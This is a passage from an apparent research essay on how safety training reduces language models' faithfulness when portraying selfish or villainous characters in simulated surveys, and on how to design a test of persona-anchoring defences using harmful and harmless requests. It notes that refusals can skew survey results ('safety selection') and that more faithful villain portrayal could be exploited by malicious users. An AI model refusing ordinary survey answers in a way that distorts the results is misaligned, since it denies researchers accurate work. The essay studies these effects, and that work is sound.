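Existing safety training may already make models worse at portraying selfish characters. *Too Good to be Bad* tested models on 800 characters at four moral levels. The average score for faithful portrayal was 3.21 for moral paragons, 3.14 for flawed but good characters, 2.71 for egoists and 2.62 for villains. The largest drop was between flawed but good characters and egoists. This matters for surveys because many real respondents put their own interests first, while few are villains. Telling the model that it was the character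 produced almost the same scores as telling it to play the character.

Highly safety-aligned models were especially poor at playing villains, which fits the paper's explanation that safety training is responsible. But the paper compared finished models that differ in many ways, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of that training. Comparing one model before and after safety training would be better evidence.

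*Identifying and Mitigating Bottlenecks in Role-Playing Agents* (2026) presents a method for portraying immoral characters more faithfully, but warns that a malicious user could exploit them more easily as a result. It says developers must consider this trade-off between fidelity and safety before deployment.

### What a joint test would record

A joint test would run the same personas with and without a defence and give each one survey questions, harmful requests and harmless requests that sound dangerous. Researchers should assign the personas through prompts, because Li, Yang and colleagues found that whether a personality is safe can depend on whether it is prompted or steered. The test should also include a random edit of the same size as the defence, several languages, and conversations long enough for a persona to weaken.

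For harmful requests, the researchers would record refusals, safe answers in character and harmful answers separately. When Lu and colleagues steered models towards the Assistant, harmful answers were mostly replaced by harmless ones rather than refusals, so counting only refusals could make an anchoring defence look ineffective. For the survey, the researchers would record the percentage choosing each option, the differences between groups and the variety of answers within each group. They should compare the defended model with both the undefended model and real people. Undefended simulations are often inaccurate, so a defence that changes the answers a great deal could accidentally bring them closer to real opinion.

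Researchers need to record missing answers separately for each group. Bose calls it "safety selection" when refusals remove more answers from some conditions of an experiment than from others. Suppose 50 simulated respondents agree with a statement and 50 disagree, and a defence makes 20 of those who disagree refuse to answer. Measured agreement rises from 50% to 62.5%, although nobody has changed their opinion.

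The samples also have to be large enough to detect modest changes. On a question that divides respondents evenly, the difference between two independent sets of 1,000 answers has a 95% margin of error of about 4.4 percentage points. Using the same simulated respondents in both conditions would usually reduce that margin. The sample should include enough simulated respondents with views that the Assistant would not normally express, because a defence that changed only their answers might barely change the overall percentages.
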